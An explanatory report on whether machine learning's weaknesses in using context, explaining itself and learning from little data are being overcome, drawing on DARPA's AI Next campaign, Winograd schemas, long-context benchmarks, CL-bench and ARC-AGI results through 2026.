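# Can machine learning's limits in understanding context, explaining itself and learning from little data be overcome within years?

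## What are the three limitations, and what would count as overcoming them?

In machine learning, a branch of artificial intelligence (AI), a program learns to do a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Face recognition, voice assistants and chatbots such as ChatGPT depend on it. In September 2018 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds high-risk research for the US military, announced AI Next, a campaign with more than $2 billion in funding. The campaign aimed to overcome what DARPA saw as machine learning's main weaknesses: systems adapted poorly to context, could not explain their results and needed very large amounts of training data.

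Not all of that money was new. DARPA (2018) referred to "new and existing programs". According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA Director Unveils AI Next Initiative to Focus on Third-Wave Artificial Intelligence*, the agency's director, Steven Walker, described a five-year plan of almost $2 billion that covered all of its AI investments. DARPA had separate programmes for common sense, explanation, labelled data and lifelong learning.

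### DARPA's three waves

The campaign was based on a short history of AI that DARPA officials had been telling for some time. John Launchbury, who ran the agency's Information Innovation Office, gave a full version in Technica Curiosa's *A DARPA Perspective on Artificial Intelligence* (2017).

In the first wave, experts turned what they knew about a narrow field into rules, and a computer worked out what followed from them. In tax software, for example, lawyers and accountants reduce the tax code to rules, and the program applies them to a user's figures. Such programs reason well inside their field, but they learn nothing and cope badly with raw sights and sounds. In 2004, DARPA challenged self-driving cars to cross about 150 miles of desert. No car got further than eight miles, because the vision software kept confusing shadows with rocks. A year later five cars finished, and Launchbury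 credits machine learning with the difference.

Machine learning is the second wave, which *DARPA Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Highnam, 2018) dates from the 1990s. Engineers build a statistical model for a particular problem and train it on a large body of data. The resulting systems can be excellent at telling one face or vowel from another, but the 2018 announcement listed four weaknesses: they depended on large amounts of high-quality training data, did not adapt to changing conditions, offered "limited performance guarantees" and could not explain their results to users. The problem of guarantees applies to the other three as well, because users can't rely much on a system that adapts or explains itself only some of the time.

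DARPA hoped for a third wave of "contextual adaptation", in which systems would build their own explanatory models of the world and use them to reason about situations they hadn't been trained for. Walker argued that machines without contextual reasoning need training for every eventuality, which no one can supply.

The waves are useful as history, but they are a poor test of whether the limitations have been overcome. In March 2023 Matt Turek, deputy director of the office that Launchbury had run, told DefenseScoop that ChatGPT belonged to the second wave and that he had not yet seen a successful example of the third (*How DARPA’s AI Forward program seeks ‘new directions’*, 2023). But he also described third-wave AI as a combination of rules and statistics, which concerns how engineers build a system rather than what it can do. A purely statistical system might adapt, explain itself and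 learn from little data, and it would then have overcome the limitations without being third-wave AI. DARPA still wants the combination. It lists AI Next as complete, but Daigle (2026) reported in *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* that in February 2026 it invited proposals for CLARA, a new programme that would tightly integrate machine learning with automated logical reasoning.

### The limitations one by one

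**Context.** Using context means applying background knowledge and the particulars of the situation to a task. Defense One's *Inside the Pentagon's Plan to Make Computers ‘Collaborative Partners’* gives the example of a program that can name the breed of a dog on the pavement but cannot determine whether the dog needs food and water. Adapting to context means responding differently when the situation changes. In GovCIO Media's *DOD Wants Third-Wave AI Tech*, a DARPA manager split this into four steps: the system has to recognise that the world has changed, characterise the change, adjust its response, and then update its model of the world. A program that adjusts its response without updating its model will have to treat the same change as new the next time it occurs.

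**Explanation.** Launchbury imagines a program that labels a photograph as a cat. If someone asks why, the only honest answer is that "cat" had the highest probability in the calculation. He would rather hear that the animal has ears, paws and fur. But that explanation would satisfy most people even if the program had relied on the sofa in the background. Highnam (2019) writes in *Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Initiatives* that DARPA wanted "accurate explanations" in a form that makes sense to people. Accuracy is the harder requirement, since an accurate explanation must name what actually produced the answer, even when the answer is wrong. Gunning's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Research at DARPA* lists questions a user might ask, including "When can I trust you?" and "How do I correct an error?" An explanation that is merely plausible would not help the user with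 either.

**Learning from few examples.** Launchbury says engineers had to show a program 50,000 or even 100,000 examples to train it to read handwriting, while a child may need one or two. Researchers call a learner more data-efficient if it needs less data to reach a given level of performance. DARPA cared about data efficiency for practical as well as scientific reasons, because people had to collect, label and check the data, and DARPA's *AI Next Campaign* calls the cost of that work prohibitive.

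### Where a language model keeps what it learns

DARPA's examples come from a time when a typical system sorted pictures or sounds. Most of the argument is now about large language models, which take in text and produce more of it. They are the technology behind ChatGPT.

A language model is a neural network, a stack of layers of simple calculations in which each layer passes its results to the next. The strength of each connection between layers is an adjustable number, called a parameter or weight. Training runs an example through the network, compares the output with the desired one, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error slightly. These steps repeat an enormous number of times.

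Text enters and leaves the model as tokens, units that are on average slightly shorter than an English word. In pre-training, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict text or other data. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, this stage uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers instead of imitating examples, a person or a program scores them, and the parameters shift towards whatever scored well. This suits mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer.

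All of these stages change the parameters. Once people are using the model, the parameters normally stay fixed, but the context window changes. This window is the text the model can take into account at one time while it answers. It holds the user's question, any accompanying documents and the model's own writing so far, which often includes a chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning a model writes before its answer. The *International AI Safety Report* gives the example of a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A model without a chain of thought answered "a sugar cube". A model with one considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle in writing, then chose the coffee bean.

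A language model can learn through training, which changes its parameters, or through in-context learning. In in-context learning, the model picks up a task from instructions or examples in its context window, and no parameters change. For example, a model given the rules of a board game invented that morning might play it properly, but it would lose the skill once the rules were removed. The paper that introduced *CL-bench* (2026) reports a direct test of this. CL-bench is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method for comparing systems, and its tasks depend on supplied documents whose contents are obscure or absent from the public internet. The researchers removed the documents from 1,000 randomly chosen tasks and gave the tasks to GPT-5.1, the model that had done best on the full benchmark. It solved 0.9% of them, so almost nothing the tasks required was in its parameters.

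Software around the model can save notes and put them back into the context window next time, which helps a good deal but doesn't change the model itself. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes in-context learning as easy to use but limiting for this reason. The boundary between learning in context and changing the model is not perfectly sharp, since some forms of reinforcement learning use the model's own worked answers to alter its parameters. In 2018 Valerie Browning, who directed DARPA's Defense Sciences Office, told Defense One that a trained system was essentially frozen, and that changing what it did meant retraining the whole thing. That is still true of a language model's parameters in ordinary use, but no longer of its behaviour within one conversation.

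### Four standards

Someone who claims that machines have overcome one of these limitations could mean any of the following:

1. The system matches people on a test.
2. It does so reliably.
3. It does so with the data and effort that a person needs.
4. It does so on material unlike its training data.

A test score is the easiest of these to obtain and the easiest to misread. Many models may have trained on a benchmark's questions, which researchers call contamination, and their scores may then measure memory. The *International AI Safety Report* notes that most developers neither track nor disclose contamination. Even without contamination, a score is an average, which can hide strange failures. Launchbury described second-wave systems as "statistically impressive, but individually unreliable".

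Measured ability depends heavily on how much reliability is required. The *International AI Safety Report* cites evaluations from 2025 in which the best systems completed software tasks that take a person just over two hours about half the time. When the evaluators required success four times in five, the limit fell to 25-minute tasks. Newer systems handle much longer tasks, so these figures are a poor guide to today's abilities, but they show that a stricter requirement can cut the measured task length to about a fifth. The requirement for explanations should arguably be higher still, because if a model's account of its decisions is true nine times in ten, the user has no way of telling which one is false.

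A program can match people on a test and still need far more data than they do. Suppose the handwriting program reads digits as accurately as an adult, but only after 100,000 examples, whereas a child can pick up a new character from one or two. Whether that difference matters depends on the job. A post office has all the digits it could want, but a historian may have only three surviving pages in an unusual hand.

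It is also hard to count the data fairly, because learners start with different prior knowledge. Launchbury describes another program that learns a character from one or two examples, because it starts with a model of how the hand moves across the page. Similarly, a language model that picks up a task from two examples in its context window also uses what it learned in pre-training, and a child has spent years looking at objects before meeting a letter. A comparison that leaves out this prior knowledge will make one learner seem to need less data than it does. The engineers' work should count too. Launchbury complains that people imagine computers simply "learn things", when a great deal of human work goes into each statistical model.

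Unfamiliar material is the standard closest to DARPA's original worry about situations that training had not covered. It is also hard to apply, because material can be unfamiliar to a machine without looking unfamiliar to a person. Launchbury retells a well-known case in which an engineer altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that people could see no difference, but a program that had recognised the panda now classified it as a gibbon with 99% certainty. Language models raise the reverse difficulty, because they have trained on so much text that a problem which looks new to the examiner may closely resemble one in the data. This is why the CL-bench team had specialists construct the material.

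### What "within years" means

DARPA's officials set no date for the third wave. Browning told Defense One that the agency's exploratory programme had no concrete timeline, and she thought the remaining challenges were even grander than those of the previous 60 years. "Within years" is vague, but a reasonable reading is about a decade, which from late 2026 means the mid-2030s. That leaves time for a new method to go from idea to working product, and it is soon enough for people to check the prediction.

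The year 2030 needs a separate answer because forecasts to that date can rely partly on present trends. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, computing power, data and algorithms can technically keep growing at close to their recent exponential pace until around 2030, though experts disagree about what that growth will achieve. After that, data, chips, money and energy may run short, or researchers may find ways around the shortage. A limitation that can be overcome by scaling up current methods could be gone by 2030. It is much harder to predict when a limitation that requires a new idea will be overcome, and a later deadline mainly gives researchers more time to find one.

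## How well do models use the information they are given?

Readers understand a sentence by using a lot of knowledge that it doesn't state. AI researchers call this knowledge common sense, and for decades many of them considered it the main obstacle to machines that use context well. Machines have passed the best-known test of it, the Winograd schema. Newer tests supply the necessary knowledge in writing and check whether a model can use it, and models score much lower on them.

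### Winograd schemas

A Winograd schema is a pair of sentences that differ in one word or phrase and contain a pronoun whose meaning depends on the difference. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave the original example in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." Here "they" refers to the councilmen, but if "feared" becomes "advocated", it refers to the demonstrators.

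Grammar doesn't show which noun the pronoun refers to, because both nouns are plural and the two sentences have the same structure. The reader has to know that councils refuse permits when they expect trouble, and that people who advocate violence give them reason to expect it. A program that lacks this knowledge and, for example, always picks the nearest noun will give the same answer for both sentences and get exactly one right.

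In 2011, Hector Levesque proposed a collection of such pairs as an alternative to the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in conversation and can do well by joking and evading questions. In *The Winograd Schema Challenge*, Levesque, Davis and Morgenstern (2012) wanted schemas that people would find easy and that a program couldn't solve by counting which words tend to occur together. In one schema, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too big (the trophy) or too small (the suitcase). "Big" and "small" go about equally well with trophies and suitcases, so it seemed a program would have to work out what it means for one thing to fit inside another.

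At a 2016 competition based on Winograd schemas, which test whether a program can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to, the best program resolved 58% of the pronouns, not much better than guessing. But in *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019) fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pre-trained language model, on a new collection of about 44,000 similar sentences. It then got 90.1% of the original schemas right.

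Critics had several reasons to doubt that RoBERTa's score of 90% meant it understood the schemas. One was that some schemas could be solved by word association. In one schema, a tree crashes through the roof of a house, and the owner has to get "it" repaired. People often write about repairing roofs and hardly ever about repairing trees, so a program can choose the roof without understanding the sentence. Trichelair and colleagues (2019), in *How Reasonable are Common-Sense Reasoning Tasks*, found such associations in about 13.5% of the schemas. That can't explain a score of 90%, though, since a program that solved only those and guessed the rest would get about 57%.

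The fine-tuning was a more serious problem. Elazar, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Back to Square One*, tested language models without it and gave credit only when a model got both sentences of a pair right. Popular models did no better than chance. Elazar and colleagues concluded that most of the apparent progress came from training on schemas, not from common sense learned in pre-training. Sakaguchi and colleagues, who were also cautious, had filtered their new collection to remove sentences with obvious word associations. RoBERTa scored 79.1% on it, against 94% for people.

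Two of the three people who proposed the test later co-wrote *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022). They accepted that machines had beaten the test, but not that they had acquired common sense.

These objections weaken the evidence from 2019, but they don't show that later models lack the ability. In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 87.5% on WinoGrande with only five examples in its prompt, so a model can do well without special training on thousands of schemas. But the sentences had been on the internet for years by then, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training.

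### Machine Common Sense

DARPA made its own attempt at the problem with Machine Common Sense, a programme announced in late 2018 that funded two approaches. Some teams were to build systems that learned about objects, places and the behaviour of other agents from experience, as infants do. The milestones came from developmental psychology and went up to the abilities of a child of about 18 months. For example, infants look longer at a scene in which a solid object seems to pass through a wall, and a system should likewise detect that something is wrong with the scene. Other teams were to build a store of everyday knowledge, largely by having machines read the web, that could answer questions about text and pictures.

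In 2022 DARPA reported that robots trained only in simulation had become better at grasping objects, coping with obstacles and changing their gait. This is a useful kind of adaptation to context, but it falls short of knowing why a council might refuse a permit. General-purpose language models arguably overtook the programme's work on question answering, since they learned to answer many such questions without a purpose-built store of knowledge.

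### Finding a fact and using a whole text

Using context requires both common sense, which a model has to bring to the task, and the ability to use the material in the context window. The largest windows now hold a million tokens or more, the equivalent of several long novels, but a model that can take in that much text may still use it badly.

The simplest test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long stretch of irrelevant text and then asks the model about it. The model needs only that sentence, however long the text is, and the question usually shares some words with it. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), which repeats part of an earlier experiment, notes that leading models had found the needle with almost perfect accuracy.

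Now suppose the text is a list of 388 questions from the public, and the task is to count how many are about places. The model has to classify each entry and keep a tally, so the work grows with the length of the list. If it classified each entry correctly 99% of the time, with independent errors, it would classify the whole list without a mistake only about one time in fifty. Some mistakes would cancel out in the total, but a longer list still gives the model more chances to make an error.

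The RULER test consists mostly of retrieval tasks, while the OOLONG test requires a model to combine information from all over a text. *Chained Recursive Language Models for Multi-Iteration Reasoning* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored 87% on RULER but 14% on OOLONG-real, the part of OOLONG that uses real conversations. The full-sized GPT-5 scored 44% on a different part of OOLONG, according to *Think, But Don't Overthink*. These figures come from researchers testing their own or each other's methods, not from OpenAI or the tests' designers. Both models date from August 2025, so the figures are better evidence of how the two kinds of task differ than of what the best models can do in late 2026.

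Software around the model can make up some of the difference. In *PEEK*, Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini a short page of notes on what a long text contains and where. Their software revised the notes as the model worked through questions about the text. On three of the hardest parts of OOLONG, the model averaged 62% with the notes and 33% with the same set-up without them. The scoring is fairly lenient, since a count that is off by one still earns 75% of the credit. The notes did not make the model any better at understanding a single entry, so part of the difficulty must lie in keeping track of a long job.

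### CL-bench

Long-context tests often use ordinary material that any patient reader could sort. CL-bench, which Tencent and Fudan University released in February 2026, uses material that is new to the model. Its designers use the term "context learning" for acquiring and applying such knowledge. Most of the tasks provide their rules, whereas in the ARC-AGI puzzles the solver has to discover them.

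Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had specialists prepare 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks, which took about 20 hours per context. The specialists invented some of the material, including a complete legal system for a fictional country, with precedents. They also altered real material, such as historical events and mathematical definitions, so that a model relying on memory would answer incorrectly. The rest came from obscure or very recent sources, such as the manuals of new products. These precautions seem to have worked, since GPT-5.1 solved under 1% of the tasks without the contexts.

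The specialists also wrote yes-or-no requirements for each task, which the researchers call rubrics. A rubric might require an answer to give a film's budget as stated in a particular source. There are 31,607 rubrics, an average of 16.6 per task. A language model, GPT-5.1, checks each answer against the task's rubrics, and the answer counts as correct only if it meets all of them.

Ten leading models solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. GPT-5.1 did best with 23.7%, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 21.1%. GPT-5.2, though newer than GPT-5.1, solved only 18.1%, partly because it failed to keep track of long chains of cause and effect and broke rules stated in the context. More reasoning helped only a little. GPT-5.1 solved 21.2% at its low reasoning setting and 23.7% at its high one.

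| Kind of task | Example | Average input (tokens) | GPT-5.1 | Average of ten models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain knowledge | Judging a case under an invented legal system | 8,300 | 25.3% | 17.9% |
| Rule systems | Analysing a position in a new game | 12,200 | 23.7% | 17.3% |
| Procedures | Finding a fault with the help of a manual | 8,500 | 23.8% | 18.5% |
| Discovery and simulation | Inferring a law from measurements | 16,700 | 18.1% | 11.8% |

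The last row contains the tasks in which a model has to infer laws from data or reason inside a simulated environment. Dou and colleagues attribute the average score of 11.8% to inferring a rule being harder than applying one. That may be right, but these tasks also have the longest inputs, and scores fall with length across the benchmark. Most models solved roughly 25–35% of tasks with contexts under 4,000 tokens and 5–10% of those above 32,000. The inference tasks also varied in difficulty. GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of those based on experimental data, which is better than its overall score, but only 16.8% of those based on observational data.

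Two groups of legal tasks allow a clearer comparison. In the first, the model has to find and apply the right provision in a set of regulations it is given. Every model solved more than 29% of these. In the second, the model has to advise on a complicated case by working out who the parties are and weighing the evidence. Models did much worse on these, and Qwen 3 Max's score was more than 25 percentage points lower. As with long texts, models find a relevant passage more easily than they combine many passages.

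The researchers also sorted the failed answers by type of error, and an answer could have more than one. Of GPT-5.1's failures, 61.5% misapplied something in the context, 55.3% ignored something relevant and 35.3% broke a formatting instruction. Only 1.4% were refusals. Weaker models' failures more often involved ignoring relevant information, with a share of 66.3% for Doubao 1.6, which came second from last. But misapplied information appeared in 60% to 66% of every model's failures. Stronger models seem to overlook less of the context without applying it much more accurately, although they also failed less often.

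In one failure, Gemini 3 Pro was given the documentation for a fleet of delivery drones. The user wanted to send hazardous material in gusting wind by calling a function that would override the safety checks, but no such function existed. The model correctly refused to use it and offered an alternative, but left out the mandatory request for airspace clearance, which was in the same documentation. It also didn't specify which drone should fly or where.

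### What a score of 23.7% means

Some failures are less serious than that one. *ContextGuard* (2026), a study of how models might audit their own answers, notes that an answer can get the main reasoning right and still fail because it misses a few scattered requirements. In an example from Dou and colleagues, GPT-5.2 had to use a table of an electron's positions to work out the angle at which the electron entered a magnetic field. Its response gave the correct angle, 27.0 degrees, and a physics teacher would probably have given it most of the marks, but it failed because it didn't explain why it assumed a particular direction for the field or state the units of the columns.

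The strict scoring could greatly lower a model's score. Suppose a model meets each rubric with the same probability, independently of the others. With 16.6 rubrics per task, its chance of meeting them all is that probability raised to the power of 16.6. Since 0.917^16.6 is about 0.237, a model that met roughly 92% of the rubrics would solve 23.7% of the tasks. On this reading, GPT-5.1 meets nearly all the rubrics, and the strict scoring makes its performance look poor.

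But the assumption of independence is not very plausible, because a single misreading can make a model fail several rubrics at once. If GPT-5.2 had calculated the electron's speed wrongly, it would also have failed the rubrics for the later steps and the final angle. Tasks also differ in difficulty, and some have many more rubrics than others, up to 114. These factors concentrate the failures in some tasks and leave others with none, so a model can solve 23.7% of the tasks while meeting far fewer than 92% of the rubrics.

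*Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1, at its medium setting, solved 22.6% of the tasks and met 76.0% of the rubrics. If rubrics were independent, a model that met 76% of them would have solved only about 1% of the tasks. GPT-5.1 missed about one rubric in four, whereas its task score would imply about one in twelve under that assumption. Gu and colleagues found the same kind of mismatch with a system based on GPT-5-mini, which met 54.5% of the rubrics and solved 14.0% of the tasks.

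Zhong and colleagues describe most of the failures as near misses, which seems too generous. They count 281 tasks in which GPT-5.1 missed exactly one requirement, about a fifth of its failures. If all of these had counted as passes, its score would have risen from about 23% to 37%. In the remaining 63% of tasks, its answer missed at least two requirements.

Their analysis of what models miss is more convincing. They distinguish rubrics about content, such as whether an answer contains the right facts, from rubrics about what they call specifications, which are rules in the context about format, order, labels, exceptions or completeness. Specifications account for 55.4% of all rubrics and about three-quarters of the single misses. For example, the instructions for a log might require an exact warning phrase whenever an event number is missing. A model that notices the gap but leaves out the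 phrase has understood the log, but software that searches for the phrase will not find the problem.

By Zhong and colleagues' count, the context contains the basis for 95.5% of these rules, while the user's question alone would suggest only 23.3%. When the researchers had GPT-5.1 list its obligations before answering, its lists covered 94.4% of the specification rubrics. It then answered, checked its draft against the list and made repairs, and its score rose to 28.1%. It did worse with a list from another task than with no list, so the extra steps alone don't explain the gain. None of twelve other methods, which included retrieving relevant passages and having the model criticise its own work, raised the score by more than a percentage point. GPT-5.1 can evidently find most of the rules when told to look for them, but it still failed more than seven tasks in ten after checking and repairing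 its drafts.

CL-bench shows that models fall well short of a demanding standard, but it can't yet measure the gap between models and people because it has no human baseline. The specialists who wrote the contexts can hardly be tested on them, and other people may lack the background. Dou and colleagues suggest giving newcomers to a field the same material and a fixed time to study it. Even a careful professional might forget to state the units, and would probably score well below 100% under all-or-nothing marking.

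### Everyday material

In April 2026 the same two institutions released a companion benchmark with 405 tasks based on group chats, personal notes, bank statements, fitness records and similar material. In *CL-bench Life*, Dou, Shen and colleagues (2026) report that the ten models tested solved 13.8% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3%. Without the contexts, GPT-5.4 solved 1.7%. Scoring is again all-or-nothing, and each task has an average of 13.2 rubrics. If meeting 60% of the rubrics were enough, GPT-5.4 would have passed about 77% of the tasks.

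Length mattered less here than in CL-bench. GPT-5.4's best score, 23.1%, was on contexts of more than 32,000 tokens. Models seem to struggle because relevant details are scattered among irrelevant ones and later messages correct earlier ones. About 80% of GPT-5.4's failures involved misusing information from the context, while 36% involved ignoring it. In group conversations, the most common error was confusing people's roles. In one case, Gemini 3.1 Pro assumed that the woman who had set up a chat channel was the senior member of the team, although a colleague was making all the final decisions.

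Many of these failures would matter to a user. One person who had lost income after an injury asked which spending habit was hurting her savings most. GPT-5.4 correctly identified convenience stores from four months of bank statements, but all its monthly totals were wrong, and it had counted withdrawals from ATMs in the stores as purchases. Records of this sort were hard for all the models, and the best score on long-term logs of exercise, health or study was 10.4%.

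The models were also inconsistent. *CL-bench Life* tested them repeatedly on a sample of 50 tasks. For every model in the sample, the share of tasks it completed successfully on every attempt fell steeply as the number of attempts grew. A single score therefore includes tasks that the model would fail if the user asked again.

Qi, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Answer*, attribute much of the difficulty to what a request leaves unsaid. In one task, a user pastes in fifty chess games, mentions that they are not comfortable with chess notation, and two turns later asks which moves they should have played. All four models in the study answered in chess notation. Across the benchmark, models met 81% of the rubrics whose words mostly appeared in the final request but only 67% of the others, which made up 82% of the total. Shared wording only roughly measures what a request makes explicit,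 but Zhong and colleagues had found much the same thing in CL-bench by classifying the rubrics themselves.

### Change since February 2026

Searches turned up no CL-bench leaderboard scores newer than those from its release, so it is unknown how much scores have changed since February 2026. Zhong and colleagues reported 28.1% in July, above the original best of 23.7%, but they got it by giving GPT-5.1 a better procedure, so the result doesn't show how newer models perform.

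There is slightly more evidence for CL-bench Life. In October 2026 Qi and colleagues ran all 405 tasks on Kimi K3, Grok 4.7, GLM-5 and GPT-6-Luna. When these models answered directly, they solved 14.6% on average, compared with 13.8% for the ten models tested in April. That increase of 0.8 percentage points is too small to mean much, especially because the two groups contained different models. The October group included nothing from Anthropic or Google, whose models had come second and third in April. When each model listed questions about the context before answering, the average rose to 21.0%. On both benchmarks, the clearest gains so far have come from making existing models work more methodically.

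Developers could probably train models to work this way without the extra software. Dou and colleagues propose reinforcement learning on unfamiliar documents, using rubrics to set the reward. This would require a cheaper way to produce good rubrics but not a new kind of model, so scores could rise quickly once developers decide to pursue them. It would also revive the doubt critics raised about RoBERTa, because a model trained on thousands of similar tasks may have learned patterns specific to the test. To rule that out, researchers would need to test the model on kinds of context that were not in its training.

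## Can systems work out an unfamiliar situation for themselves?

CL-bench gives a model the rules in most of its tasks and tests whether it can apply them. A truly unfamiliar situation comes without stated rules, so a person has to look around, try things and form a theory. The best-known tests of that ability are the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which began as puzzles with coloured grids and now include games without instructions. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.50% on the games. By September another had scored 99.9%, though a good part of that rise came from the software around the model.

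### Chollet's definition of intelligence

The AI researcher François Chollet designed the first of these tests because he thought the field was wrong to measure intelligence by skill at individual tasks. Programs had beaten people at games such as Go, but a developer can produce skill at almost any single task by supplying enough training data or building the right knowledge into the program. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

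Suppose one program needs ten rounds of practice to play a new card game as well as another does after ten million. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's definition the first is far more intelligent, unless someone had already programmed it with the tactics. A fair test of intelligence therefore has to use a new task and control for what the system knew at the start and how much experience it had.

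Chollet's puzzles, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), are meant to do this. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to infer the rule that turns each input into its output. Suppose the first input shows two hollow blue boxes on a black background, and in the output the larger box is filled with red and the smaller one is unchanged. The rule might be "fill the larger box", but the larger box is on the left, so it might also be "fill the box on the left". In the second pair, the larger box is on the right, and it is again filled with red. The third pair has three boxes, and only the largest is filled. The solver then gets a new input with five boxes and has to produce the whole output grid.

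The three pairs are all the solver sees of this rule. It should need no prior knowledge beyond what psychologists call core knowledge, such as the ideas that a box is an object, has an inside and can be larger than another box. To keep the rules new, the organisers score systems on unpublished puzzles.

### From puzzles to games

| Version | Launch | Typical time for a person | Early best score | Best score by 20 November 2026 |
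|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 30 seconds per puzzle | about 20% (2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 5 minutes per puzzle | 3.0% (May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 8 minutes per solved game | 0.50% (March 2026) | 100.00% |

The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit Chollet co-founded, runs the benchmarks and tells their history in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying huge numbers of combinations of hand-written grid operations. Larger language models did not help much, and in March 2026 those that answered without a chain of thought were still doing badly. Test-time training and long chains of thought worked better. Test-time training, in which a system adjusts its parameters while taking the test, raised the best competition score to 53.5% in 2024. OpenAI's o3 used a long chain of thought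 to get the result that ARC Prize announced in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024).

ARC-AGI-2 has the same format, but its puzzles combine several steps or rules. More than 400 untrained people took part in tests to make sure that people could solve every puzzle. Leading models' scores rose from 3.0% to 95.0% in about sixteen months. Systems also varied widely in cost. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the best competition entry of 2025 scored 24% at $0.20 per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey of ARC systems, found that systems with similar accuracy could differ in efficiency by a factor of more than a thousand.

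In ARC-AGI-3, the player has to gather its own evidence. Each game appears on a 64-by-64 grid in up to 16 colours. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell, but nobody explains what the controls do or how to win. The first level is easy enough to finish by luck, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols, and they wait for each move, so quick reflexes don't help.

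ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games, but a game qualified if at least two of the ten members of the public who tried it completed every level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the published games. OpenAI benefits from a low human figure, but the scoring method makes a figure well below 100% likely.

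### How ARC-AGI-3 scores a run

The score depends on how many actions a system takes, because each action is a piece of experience with the game. Thinking between actions is free. The calculation has five steps:

1. For each level the system completes, count its actions, *a*.
2. Rank the people who completed that level by their number of actions and take the middle one. With an even number of people, take the less efficient of the middle two. That person's count is the human baseline, *h*.
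3. Divide *h* by *a* and square the result. A system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The most it can get for any level is 115%, so that one clever shortcut can't make up for many failures.
4. Average the levels of the game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. Unfinished levels count as zero. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed.
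5. Average the scores of all the games.

The score for a single level is the smaller of 1.15 and (*h*/*a*)². The formula printed in the launch paper also squares the 115% limit, but the paper's text and the official scoring program, as *VISTA* (2026) describes it, do not.

Suppose a game has five levels, and the baselines for the first three are 10, 20 and 30 actions. A system completes them in 10, 40 and 30 actions and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25%, 100%, 0% and 0%. The weighted total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 = 4.5, out of a possible 15, so it scores 30% for the game. A system that finished all five levels but took twice the baseline number of actions on each would score only 25%. The score is therefore not the share of games solved. An average person could get 48% under this scoring because the baseline leaves out everyone who failed the level, and half of those who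 passed needed at least as many actions as the baseline.

### Scores from March to September 2026

At the launch in March, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 0.50%, as rescored in April. The next few models barely improved on that. ARC Prize analysed 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 and attributed their scores of under 1% to three recurring reasoning errors, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in July, and ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reported 30.16% for that model.

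OpenAI's researchers examined their own models' failures and attributed much of the confusion to the harness, the software that controls what a model sees, retains and can do in a test. OpenAI's models reason privately before they reply, but the official harness deleted this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work the game out again each turn from a list of its moves and its brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the 25 published games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced only a sixth as much text. Some of the errors that ARC Prize had analysed as failures of reasoning were therefore evidently due to the deleted information.

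ARC Prize now tests models in two ways:

- The **Standard harness** is the same for every company's model. It supplies all the information needed to solve the game, but between turns the model keeps only the notes it chose to write in its visible reply.
- The **Provider Adapter harness** uses the developer's own features for managing context. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the private reasoning from one turn to the next and summarises long conversations.

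Neither harness normally gives the model tools such as a program for running code. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports how OpenAI's new flagship model performed with each harness on 55 games that ARC Prize keeps off the public internet. The "reasoning effort" setting controls how much reasoning the model does before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Provider Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Provider Adapter cost (rounded) |
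|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

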